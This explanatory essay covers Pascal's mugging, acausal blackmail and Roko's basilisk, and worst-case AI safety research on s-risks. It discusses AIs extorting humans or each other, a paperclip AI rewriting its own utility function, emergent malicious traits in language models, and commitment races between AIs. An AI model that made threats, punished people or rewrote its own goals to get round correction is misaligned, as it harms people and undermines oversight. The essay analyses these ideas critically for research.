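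The result changes if paying doesn't reliably prevent the harm. Suppose a fifth of the genuine threateners cause the suffering even after the charity pays, perhaps out of spite or by accident. If the charity pays, 20 threats a year then lead to 0.2 expected catastrophes, compared with 0.05 if it refuses. Refusing is better however large the catastrophe is, because it makes the catastrophe less likely.

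Refusing to pay prevents catastrophes only if it deters people who could really carry out the threat. Deterring impostors just saves money. We can reasonably guess how human extortionists respond to incentives, but nobody knows whether Pascal's reputation for refusing would deter an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

An agent could also make refusal credible by changing its values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. Even a 10⁻¹² chance that the threat is genuine could be enough to make the AI comply, so it might change its utility function to make itself immune to such threats. By its original values, though, the change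 is worthwhile only if the AI saves more paperclips by deterring threats than it loses by refusing those that are still made.

### Ignoring or capping the threat

Probability discounting makes an agent harder to exploit. Monton's threshold is higher than the probability Pascal assigns to Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise, so an agent who used it would ignore the offer, however large. But the agent would not discount a threat with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine, so the mugger could again demand more by threatening more.

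To avert a threat, an agent with a bounded value function will give up at most the bound multiplied by the threat's probability. A credible extortionist can still profit, but exaggerating the threatened suffering stops helping once its disvalue is near the bound.

Someone who cares only about expected suffering and counts every year of it equally can't use either method. They can still refuse if larger threats are sufficiently less likely, if the effects of paying and refusing balance out, or if a policy of refusal reduces expected suffering. These conditions depend on facts about the world, so none guarantees that refusing is always right.

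### Muggers and moonshots

Most people would refuse the mugger but might support a research project that was just as unlikely to succeed. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek asks what could justify treating the two cases differently if their expected values are the same.

In Kaczmarek's first case, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, called Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but thinks we may refuse the first but not the second.

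He explains that snow in Los Angeles would be unlikely but not outlandish. It could happen without changing our understanding of how the world works, just as a fair coin could land heads ten times in a row. The magic spell could work only if we were badly wrong about the world. Kaczmarek proposes that a rational person may ignore outcomes that are possible only on models of the world they scarcely believe, provided their total credence in those models is tiny.

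The last condition is important. Suppose someone has built a device that will destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. If they think the theories are equally likely, they can't ignore the danger just because it would be outlandish if the second theory were true.

The principle prevents a mugger from compensating for an implausible story by raising the stakes. Kaczmarek doesn't claim it prevents all exploitation, since the warlord could be lying. He also admits that it can permit strange choices between outlandish bets. If two bets are equally unlikely to pay off but the first offers twice as much, a person could ignore the first prize, count the second, and choose the worse bet.

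Which s-risks a person can dismiss depends heavily on which models of the world they take seriously. Someone who gives a 20% chance to digital minds being able to suffer can't dismiss their suffering as outlandish, while someone who puts that chance at one in a million might be able to dismiss most scenarios that depend on it. The second person would still have to decide how unlikely a model must be before they can ignore it, which is the old problem of choosing a threshold, applied to models instead of individual outcomes.

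The principle also doesn't limit the weight of long shots within models we accept. The research project described earlier lowers a 10% risk of astronomical suffering by 10⁻¹². If no part of that scenario is outlandish, Kaczmarek's principle doesn't permit us to ignore it, and expected value theory still favours the project over the clinic. A person could therefore refuse every mugger who claims magical powers and still be fanatical about s-risks.

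The stranger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* takes advantage of this by making a case for a free pint that doesn't rely on magic. Kaczmarek replies that, as we understand the world, there are limits to what any individual can realistically do, so the stranger can't keep raising the stakes without eventually claiming something fantastic. But he may not need to raise them very far, since a pint costs little and the realistic stakes are already enormous.

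### Who is easiest to exploit

Whether giving great weight to extreme suffering makes people more vulnerable to threats depends on what they would have to give up. Suppose a mugger demands something worth one happy year and threatens a million years of severe suffering. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally will comply if the threat has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine. If they give suffering a thousand times as much weight, that threshold falls to one in a billion.

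The extra weight makes no difference if the money would otherwise have prevented severe suffering, because the suffering threatened and the suffering the money would have prevented both count a thousand times as much. A charity devoted to preventing severe suffering should therefore be no easier to mug than one that gives suffering ordinary weight but would have spent the money on the same work.

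Strict lexical views are the most vulnerable to such threats, since any chance that the threat is genuine justifies giving up every lesser good. Under them, the only reason to refuse is that giving in might increase extreme suffering elsewhere, for instance by encouraging other muggers.

Some suffering-focused views are also harder to exploit in one respect. A strong negative utilitarian would turn down Bostrom's mugger, because 1,000 quadrillion happy days are worth nothing on that view unless they also relieve suffering. The mugger would have to promise to prevent suffering or threaten to cause it. But as the paperclip example shows, a mugger can make threats against anyone whose values are known and unbounded, whether or not those values concern suffering.

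Someone can be easy to exploit and still have coherent preferences. A person who hands a wallet to an armed robber may be making the best choice available. The same could be true of someone who pays Pascal's mugger, given their beliefs and values. Their mistake, if they are making one, may be that they trust the mugger too much or haven't considered how paying affects future threats. A money pump, by contrast, exposes a problem in the preferences themselves, because it works even on someone who has no false beliefs. A general anti-fanatic can refuse every mugger and still be money-pumped, because they accept every trade in Tarsney's cycle.

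Unbounded utility raises a separate problem even without a mugger. According to LessWrong's reference page on Pascal's mugging, Peter de Blanc proved that expected utility is undefined for an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and can assign unboundedly large utilities to what it might observe. The page cautions that this does not show every unbounded utility function to be inconsistent, since the result also depends on how the agent assigns probabilities. An agent can avoid the problem if its credences fall fast enough as the stakes rise, but it then needs good reasons for those credences.

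## Acausal blackmail and Roko's basilisk

A charity that refuses every threat can deter new ones only if the people who might threaten it learn about its policy. In acausal blackmail, the two sides have no contact. The victim predicts that some agent would punish disobedience, the agent predicts how the victim will respond, and the victim gives in to a threat that nobody has made. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, in which the supposed threatener is an AI that doesn't exist yet.

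### Deciding when someone can predict the decision

Whether such a threat could work depends partly on how the two sides make decisions. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would cause the best results. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of two people who reason identically and must choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate. Each gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither can affect the other's choice, and each gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the other does, so if both follow causal decision theory, they defect and get $1,000 each.

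Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost $1 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether the house is infested sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and the homeowner will pay, or if it is infested and the homeowner won't. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an evidential reasoner pays, even though the payment has no effect on whether there are termites.

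Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent makes the decision with the best outcome, taking into account that accurate predictions of its reasoning would have been different if it had decided differently. Under this theory, the two identical reasoners cooperate and the homeowner keeps the $1,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains the closely related updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for responding to observations before taking any of them into account.

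The difference matters most in a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A causal or evidential reasoner who finds the program running will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts it. A functional reasoner would refuse even with the program running, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts it.

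Refusing can lose money if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If she wrongly starts the program against 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, still less than the $1,000 payment. At 0.11%, the average loss is $1,100, and functional decision theory recommends paying. As with the charity, the case for refusing weakens as the threats grow. If someone threatens 10²⁰ years of suffering and demands something as bad as one year of it, even functional decision theory recommends refusing only if the error rate is below 10⁻²⁰.

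### Roko's post and its reception

In July 2010 a user called Roko applied similar ideas to AI in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the mechanism with the example of Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, a program that someone will build later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. If Alice knows Bob's code and is certain he will exist, she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob has never asked for it.

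Bob needs an unusual decision theory to carry out his threat, since punishing Alice can't change whether she paid. If he followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't waste resources on punishing her, and Alice could see this in his code. Alice doesn't need an unusual decision theory to give in, because her payment would affect how Bob later treats her.

In Roko's version, Bob was a benevolent superintelligent AI acting on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a way of pursuing human goals that allows for moral progress. Such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, because they could better model the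 AI. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

People later named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument supposedly put the listener at risk. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He then deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. One reason he gave was that the post might cause nightmares, which Roko said one person had already had.

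Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled at" Roko. He said he had never believed the original scenario, but had worried that some variant might work and saw no benefit in exposing people to it. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he called removing the post "a huge mistake".

The ban drew attention to the argument and stopped LessWrong users from explaining what they thought of it. Most commenters had rejected it, but an editor at RationalWiki took the deletion as evidence that they believed it. RationalWiki's coverage was the main source on the incident for several years, and its editors wrongly thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's AI plans. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The basilisk also helped bring Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together, according to The Conversation's *Elon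 Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*.

The argument has frightened some people. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote that a worried new user turned up about once a month. Explanations rarely satisfied these users, so Raemon also suggested exercise, time with friends or a therapist. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting post from April 2026, acknowledges an apparent consensus on LessWrong that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans. Readers voted the post's score down to −8.

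### Five premises

For the basilisk to give anyone a reason to obey, all of the following would have to be true:

1. An AI with this policy will exist.
2. The AI and the person can model each other accurately enough.
3. Carrying out the punishment would serve the AI's goals.
4. The person's choice is correlated with the AI's policy.
5. No rival agent makes the opposite demand.

The first premise requires an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it, which is a much stronger assumption than superintelligent AI alone. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would do this at "~0", and said that if he expected it from a particular design he would build a different one. The 2026 post drops the assumption of benevolence and considers any AI whose goals depend on its own existence. Many more AIs fit this description, but a person who tries to help one of them can't know which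 of the others they might be helping instead.

The second premise fails for humans, at least today. Nobody knows the code of a future superintelligence the way Alice knows Bob's. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they were trying. Raemon adds that vaguely imagining a future AI isn't the same as simulating one. The AI would also have to work out from surviving records how a particular person would have responded to a different policy. The 2026 post suggests that the AI could simulate roughly average minds instead, but that would reveal little about any one person.

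Punishment would also have to benefit the AI enough to justify the resources it uses. It can't change the past, but an AI that followed functional decision theory might still punish people if having that policy had made them more likely to help. However, people today can respond only to the idea of a punishing AI, and they have the same idea whether or not any AI later punishes them. The AI would therefore do better to let them believe the threat and never carry it out. A commenter on Raemon's post asked why real punishment couldn't make cooperation slightly more likely. It could only if people today could tell which future AIs were bluffing.

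The 2026 post replies that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small fraction of possible worlds. If the punishment used a millionth of the AI's resources on average, the policy would have to increase the AI's probability of existing by about one part in a million to be worthwhile. But if nobody's behaviour depends on whether the AI really punishes anyone, the increase is zero, and even a punishment that uses very few resources is wasteful.

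The fourth premise requires the kind of dependence that exists between two identical reasoners, but a person and a superintelligence might endorse the same decision theory and still reason very differently. DiGiovanni makes this point about AI systems in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), noting that they might model a problem differently or notice different evidence. Even a strong correlation wouldn't necessarily help the blackmailer, because an AI that could predict a person accurately enough to blackmail them could also predict a refusal.

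The last premise faces the same objection as Pascal's Wager and the mugging, because one AI might punish people who didn't help it while a competitor punished those who did. The 2026 post answers that AIs capable of competing acausally could presumably cooperate acausally too, but nobody today could know what they would agree to demand. Raemon quotes Andrew Critch's view that distant civilisations capable of such reasoning would be more likely to settle on general norms than to make deals one at a time, but calls the question unsettled.

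### Does it help to be someone who refuses?

If all five premises were true, a person could still try to remove the AI's motive for blackmail by refusing on principle to give in. Nobody gains by threatening a rock, because a rock can't give in. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish the agent for how it makes decisions. On this view, agents benefit from being able to accept mutually beneficial offers but not from being able to respond to threats.

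The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this reasoning in his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks they should obviously pay. They already face blackmail, so it doesn't help them that people who refuse may be less likely to face it. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

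Schwarz also thinks our values can give us most of the benefits of refusing blackmail, without a new decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten them.

A policy of refusal, whether it comes from pride or from a decision theory, deters threats only if the threatener takes it into account. Daniel Kokotajlo describes this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Similarly, if a victim commits to refusing while a threatener commits to punishing refusal, the threat is carried out. Even two AIs each committed only to punishing bullies could go to war if they disagreed about what counts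 as bullying.

Suppose two AIs are dividing resources and each must either insist on a large share or compromise. If both compromise, each gets 5 units. If only one insists, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they fight and each loses 100. Insisting is worthwhile only for an AI that is more than about 96% sure the other will compromise, but if both are that confident, they fight. DiGiovanni argues that being updateless doesn't prevent this, because each AI may avoid basing its choice on the other's demand so that the other can't exploit it.

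Yudkowsky proposes refusing unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. If two people are splitting $10 and one insists on $6, the other should agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The one demanding $6 then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for an equal split. DiGiovanni replies that this prevents conflict only if the other side adjusts to the policy or has adopted it too. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic that commitments to retaliate would deter threats, but concedes that whoever commits first seems to gain too much.

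An Alignment Forum article says that nobody has yet formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium. This open problem matters for advanced AIs that can inspect each other's commitments, but it gives little support to the basilisk, because people today can't observe any commitment a future AI might make.

### Imagined stakes and a demand to obey

The basilisk is an extreme case of the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises a probability of 1 in 100, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability that all five are true is then 10⁻¹⁰. If the imagined punishment is 10¹⁵ years of suffering, the expected suffering from disobedience is 100,000 years, enough to outweigh almost any personal sacrifice. If each probability is 1 in 10,000 instead, the combined probability falls to 10⁻²⁰, but imagining 10²⁵ years of suffering gives the same expected suffering,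 and no evidence supports any of these figures.

The earlier ways of limiting fanaticism help to different degrees. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion excludes the second version but not the first. Capping badness at 10¹² years of suffering limits the expected badness to 100 years in the first version and makes it negligible in the second. But a person who rejects the premises, or thinks the opposite demand is equally likely, can refuse without either method.

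The 2026 post argues that the basilisk differs from Pascal's mugging because someone might build the AI on Earth within a few decades. That is a reasonable point about whether powerful AI will exist, but it doesn't make the basilisk's other premises more plausible.

Unlike most suffering risks, the basilisk also makes a demand. An AI would have a motive for acausal blackmail only if it expected people to give in, so being willing to obey could make the blackmail more worthwhile, whereas preparing for a flood doesn't make the flood more likely. Someone can therefore work to prevent AI systems from causing vast suffering without accepting any reason to obey a hypothetical one.

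### Threats between agents that can communicate

Researchers on suffering risks take threats between real agents much more seriously. *Factors of extortion scenarios* classes such threats as an agential s-risk, because carrying them out could cause a great deal of suffering. In its example, two people have $10,000 each, and one has a button that would destroy all of the other's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she always carries out her threat when he refuses, the threat is profitable only if he is more than one-third likely to pay.

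In ordinary blackmail, both people exist, the demand is explicit, and either can gather evidence about what the other will do. The same could be true of powerful AI systems that control resources and have conflicting goals. Kokotajlo points out that an AI might be able to commit itself to a threat by altering its own code, which a person can't do. Two programs that can read each other's code could also base their actions on what they find. DiGiovanni notes that this doesn't require an acausal decision theory.

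Acausal threats between advanced AIs are harder to dismiss than the basilisk. A commenter on Raemon's post agrees that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what happens once AI is developed and human limitations no longer provide protection.

DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, but doesn't think intelligence guarantees it. Each side may have private information about its strength and suspect the other of bluffing, or may commit to a demand before knowing what the other will accept. One response is to look for "safe Pareto improvements", changes in how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on these in April 2026. DiGiovanni considers them the closest thing to a general solution so far, but not a complete one.

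## The case for worst-case AI safety without fanatical premises

Work on threats between AI systems is part of worst-case AI safety, a field that tries to make the worst outcomes of advanced AI less likely or less severe, even if other safety efforts fail. Most AI safety research is about alignment, or getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* sets the less ambitious goal of preventing AI systems from creating large amounts of suffering as a means to some other end, and keeping their conflicts with each other or with humans from escalating into catastrophes.

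An aligned AI could still fall short of this goal, because another AI might threaten it, or the person it obeys might be cruel. Baumann expects few strong trade-offs between the two kinds of work, but thinks it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment research were also the best way to prevent s-risks.

The early case for the field didn't rely on tiny probabilities. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, say that a risk merits work only if it is severe, has a reasonable probability, and can be reduced. A fanatic would drop the probability condition whenever the stakes were high enough. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks meet all three conditions and are about as probable as extinction. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, but says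 this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks.

### Recent work

One of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main research programmes studies how language models acquire malicious traits. Its researchers contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated situations. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple training technique that can prevent this. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic has also found inoculation prompting effective.

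The other programme is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in bargaining that leave no party worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a workshop in February and early tests of whether current models make commitments that would rule these improvements out. It also reports that a staff shortage is holding the programme back. Of the eight summer fellows, six worked on malicious traits and only one on safe Pareto improvements.

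The Center for Reducing Suffering focuses more on developing ideas and recruiting people. It planned a second six-week introductory fellowship for early 2026. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* sought $200,000, enough for about three full-time staff. In *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, it proposes making the reduction of suffering an explicit aim of AI policy. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a paper from July 2026, warns that even an AI aligned with society's present values could lock in society's neglect of suffering.

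### What each argument has to show

Let P be the chance of a catastrophe, f the fraction of that chance that a programme removes, and S the years of severe suffering the catastrophe would cause. Let c be the suffering that the same money would certainly prevent elsewhere, and b the suffering that the programme prevents through side benefits. The programme comes out ahead if

P × f × S + b > c

Suppose a programme employs 50 people for ten years at $100,000 a year each, or $50 million in total, and that spending the same money on reducing present suffering would prevent a million years of it. The probabilities below are only illustrative, since nobody has good estimates, but they show how large the stakes must be for each programme to be worthwhile.

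### Making threats less harmful

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives threateners something harmless to target. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats and makes herself care as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as about staying alive. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still hand over money, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a sphere.

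Suppose an AI faces 1,000 serious threats and refuses half of them, and a fifth of the refused threats are carried out. The result is 100 catastrophes. If 90% of threateners target the surrogate goal instead, the number falls to ten. The AI still gives in 500 times, so the threateners lose nothing. This is an advantage over a policy of refusing all threats, which might lead threateners to punish anyone who adopts it.

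Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could respond in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios with two versions of each threat. For example, someone might threaten to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business, or to burn $100. A model with the surrogate goal should be equally likely to give in to either.

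Training the model on examples worked much better than instructing it to adopt the goal. So did using three separate prompts, in which the model first detected a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation without being told about surrogate goals. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. These results concern only the target of a threat. A threatener would also have to believe that the AI really cares about the surrogate goal. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

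Simulated conflict is another way to limit the damage. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. This reduces suffering only if the simulation contains no minds that suffer.

The argument for this work might assume a 10% chance that powerful AIs will be able to make binding threats against each other, a 10% chance that bargaining between them then fails badly, and a 10% chance that the failure causes astronomical suffering. The probability of catastrophe, P, is then 1 in 1,000. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, so the work matters mainly where AIs or their developers would otherwise rule them out by mistake. If those cases make up a fifth of the risk and research prevents a twentieth of them, the fraction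 of the risk it removes, f, is 1%. The programme then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cause more than 10¹¹ years of severe suffering.

A break-even point of 10¹¹ years of severe suffering is modest by the standards of s-risks. If each of the 70 billion land animals killed on farms in a year suffers severely for six weeks, farming causes about 8 billion years of severe suffering annually, so the break-even point equals about twelve years of farming. However, Baumann considers large-scale threats very unlikely. If each of the three 10% figures were 1%, the break-even point would be 10¹⁴ years.

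### Avoiding near-misses

A near-miss is an AI whose goals are almost right but contain a disastrous error. An AI trying to fill the universe with happy minds might create miserable ones by mistake, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no goal involving minds. Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI that represents everything humans value as a quantity V and tries to maximise it. A small change could make it maximise −V and so bring about whatever humans consider worst.

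Yudkowsky proposes keeping AI designs far away from errors that could lead to a world worse than death. If an AI never represents human values in full, reversing its goal won't specify how to create such a world. Another safeguard is a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. This goal is hard to choose well, because an AI that fell back on reducing suffering would give other powerful AIs a reason to threaten to cause suffering.

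Suppose there is a 10% chance that a very powerful AI has nearly correct goals and, if it does, a 1% chance that the error in them causes astronomical suffering. P is again 1 in 1,000. If better designs remove 5% of this risk, they lower P by 1 in 20,000, and the break-even point is 2 × 10¹⁰ years. Research on detecting errors in an AI's goals would also help ordinary alignment, which lowers the real cost.

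The case for preventing an exact reversal is different. If its chance is one in a billion and a check would halve it, the check lowers the risk by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At the full price of $50 million, the break-even point would be 2 × 10¹⁵ years. But if the check costs $50,000, the same money could prevent only 1,000 years of suffering elsewhere, so the break-even point is 2 × 10¹² years. A remote risk can therefore justify a cheap precaution even if it doesn't justify devoting a career to it.

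Alignment research might increase s-risks by making near-misses more likely. Suppose more research turns ten percentage points' worth of completely misaligned outcomes into nine points of success and one point of near-misses. If 1% of complete misses and 0.1% of successes lead to astronomical suffering, the research raises the overall risk only if more than about 9% of near-misses do. In the comments on Baumann's introduction, one reader argues that the worst failures would never arise if nobody tried to align AI. The reply is that completely misaligned AIs could also cause suffering as a by-product or through conflict, and that it is unclear whether more research makes near-misses more or less likely. Work aimed specifically at near-misses doesn't depend on settling this.

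### Safeguards for digital minds

If pain is an efficient way to control behaviour, an AI indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of worker programs that feel it. Sotala and Gloor call these programs suffering subroutines. It might also run detailed simulations of people or animals without caring what happened to them. An AI that cared about humans might still do either, because its concern might not extend to minds unlike ours.

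Safeguards would begin with research into which kinds of computation can suffer. Developers could then assess new systems before copying them in large numbers, and choose designs that do the same work without anything resembling pain. Rules would probably be easier to introduce before an industry depended on such systems. The drawbacks include restrictions on useful systems that turn out to feel nothing.

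Suppose there is a 10% chance that people or AIs create vast numbers of digital minds capable of suffering, and a 10% chance that those minds suffer on an astronomical scale. P is then 1 in 100. Rules made now might be forgotten or ignored, so suppose they remove only a thousandth of the risk, lowering P by 1 in 100,000. The break-even point is then 10¹¹ years.

If we replace the first 10% with the one-in-a-million estimate from a respondent to the 2026 expert survey, the rules lower the risk by only 10⁻¹⁰, and the break-even point rises to 10¹⁶ years. So people who disagree about the value of these safeguards may have the same attitude to small probabilities and disagree only about machine consciousness.

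### Keeping AI out of cruel hands

Sotala and Gloor point out that public cruelty has been popular entertainment in many societies, and that advanced technology could let cruel people keep their victims alive indefinitely. They imagine an AI instructed to give every living person a planet or galaxy to govern without rules. Even if only one in a million of eight billion people used this power for torture, there would be 8,000 planets or galaxies where torture took place.

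Safeguards could include protecting powerful models from theft, requiring several people to approve dangerous uses, and preventing any single leader from gaining permanent control. Developers also need to prevent AI systems from becoming malevolent themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models for this reason.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that one person or a small group gains lasting control of the most powerful AI, and a 1% chance that they would then use it to cause astronomical suffering. P is then 1 in 10,000. If safeguards remove 2% of this risk, they lower P by two in a million, and the break-even point is 5 × 10¹¹ years.

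The side benefits may matter more than this calculation. A more ordinary dictatorship might make 100 million people suffer severely for 50 years, or 5 billion years in total. If the chance of such a dictatorship is also 1%, and the safeguards remove 2% of that risk too, they prevent a million years of suffering in expectation. The money could have prevented the same amount elsewhere, so the programme breaks even without counting s-risks.

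### Which programmes pass the three tests

The earlier tests for fanaticism were to ignore the smallest probabilities, cap the stakes, and refuse to let larger stakes make up for ever smaller probabilities. The table lists the illustrative figures.

| Programme | Chance of the catastrophe | Reduction in that chance | Break-even stakes, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making threats less harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹¹ |
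| Avoiding near-misses | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Cheap check for a reversed goal | 1 in a billion | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Digital minds, if 10% likely to exist and be able to suffer | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| Digital minds, at one in a million | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| Keeping AI out of cruel hands | 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10¹¹, or none with side benefits |

With a threshold of one in a million, the reversed-goal check and the pessimistic version of the digital-minds programme fail the first test. The other four pass, whether we apply the threshold to the catastrophe or to the programme's effect. But if we divide each effect among 50 workers, only the near-miss programme still reaches the threshold, so someone who ignores any smaller personal contribution would have to turn down most of these jobs.

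A cap of 10¹⁵ years excludes only the pessimistic digital-minds programme. Even a cap a thousand times lower would not exclude the four programmes that pass the first test. These four also easily meet the condition for stochastic dominance if background suffering is as uncertain as Tarsney's estimates suggest, the catastrophe is large enough, and the other assumptions hold.

The third test depends on how people defend a programme. With stakes fixed at 10¹⁵ years, the work on threats stops being worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than one in a billion. Its defenders can state this limit in advance, and the work would still be worthwhile if their estimate were 10,000 times too optimistic. The reversed-goal check can pass the same way, with a limit of one in a trillion. It would fail if its defenders answered every lower probability by pointing out that a reversed AI might cause as much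 suffering as physics allows.

### Whether the work would help

All of these results assume that the programmes achieve something. Baumann thinks worst-case safety may be more tractable than alignment, because avoiding particular disasters requires less than getting all of human values right. But he acknowledges that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI, in which case the narrower aim saves little effort. One commenter on his introduction had come to think that most of their own earlier proposals were too clumsy to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Measurement Research Agenda* is "fairly uncertain" that research on present models will produce methods that work on later ones.

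Baumann also argued that the field would stay neglected, because companies profit from AI that follows instructions but not from precautions against s-risks. The work on malicious traits is a partial exception, since leading AI companies took it up quickly. Their involvement makes it more likely that someone will use the results, but less likely that an additional donation will make the difference.

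A larger worry is that the work could make things worse. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer who, as a precaution, forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Safe Pareto improvements could also encourage aggressive bargaining. For example, AIs that fear real wars might make modest demands and end up in conflict 1% of the time. If they expected a simulated war instead, they might demand more and end up in conflict 10% of the time. If a fifth of their counterparts then refused to use the simulation, 2% of negotiations would lead to real wars, twice as many as before. DiGiovanni therefore wants AIs to make the same demands as they would without the safeguard, but ensuring this is an open problem.

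If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering a risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, the expected reduction is a fifth of what it would be if the programme were certain to lower the risk, and the break-even stakes rise fivefold. At even odds, the expected reduction is zero, so no stakes are large enough to justify the programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes the possibility of raising the risk seriously and is developing ways to judge when its own interventions are safe to carry out, though much of that research isn't public.

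Some critics go further and say we are clueless about our effects on the distant future. Suppose a new rule or norm has a 10% chance of disappearing each decade. About a third of its expected effect remains after a century, but less than 1 in 30,000 remains after a thousand years. One answer is to focus on choices that may soon become permanent, such as the goals and commitments built into the first very powerful AIs. If there is a 1% chance that such a choice lasts, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 shrinks to 1 in 10 million. The work on threats would then need stakes of 10¹³ years, so it would still pass the second test at a cap of 10¹⁵.

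This doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the lasting effect would be good or bad. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, Baumann asks whether some of the more speculative scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging, and says people can legitimately conclude that s-risks are too unlikely or intractable to be a top priority. He asks only that they examine the pathways and possible countermeasures before concluding this.

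### Narrow or broad strategies

People who accept the case for working on worst outcomes still have to decide how narrowly to focus on particular scenarios. In the essay on fat tails for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding compares choosing a scenario to drawing the longest of a hundred tickets. If our knowledge is mostly speculation, we will probably draw the wrong one. We also tend to act as if our favourite hypothesis were certain. Vinding therefore gives considerable weight to research on priorities and to building a larger movement, which could help with many risks at once.

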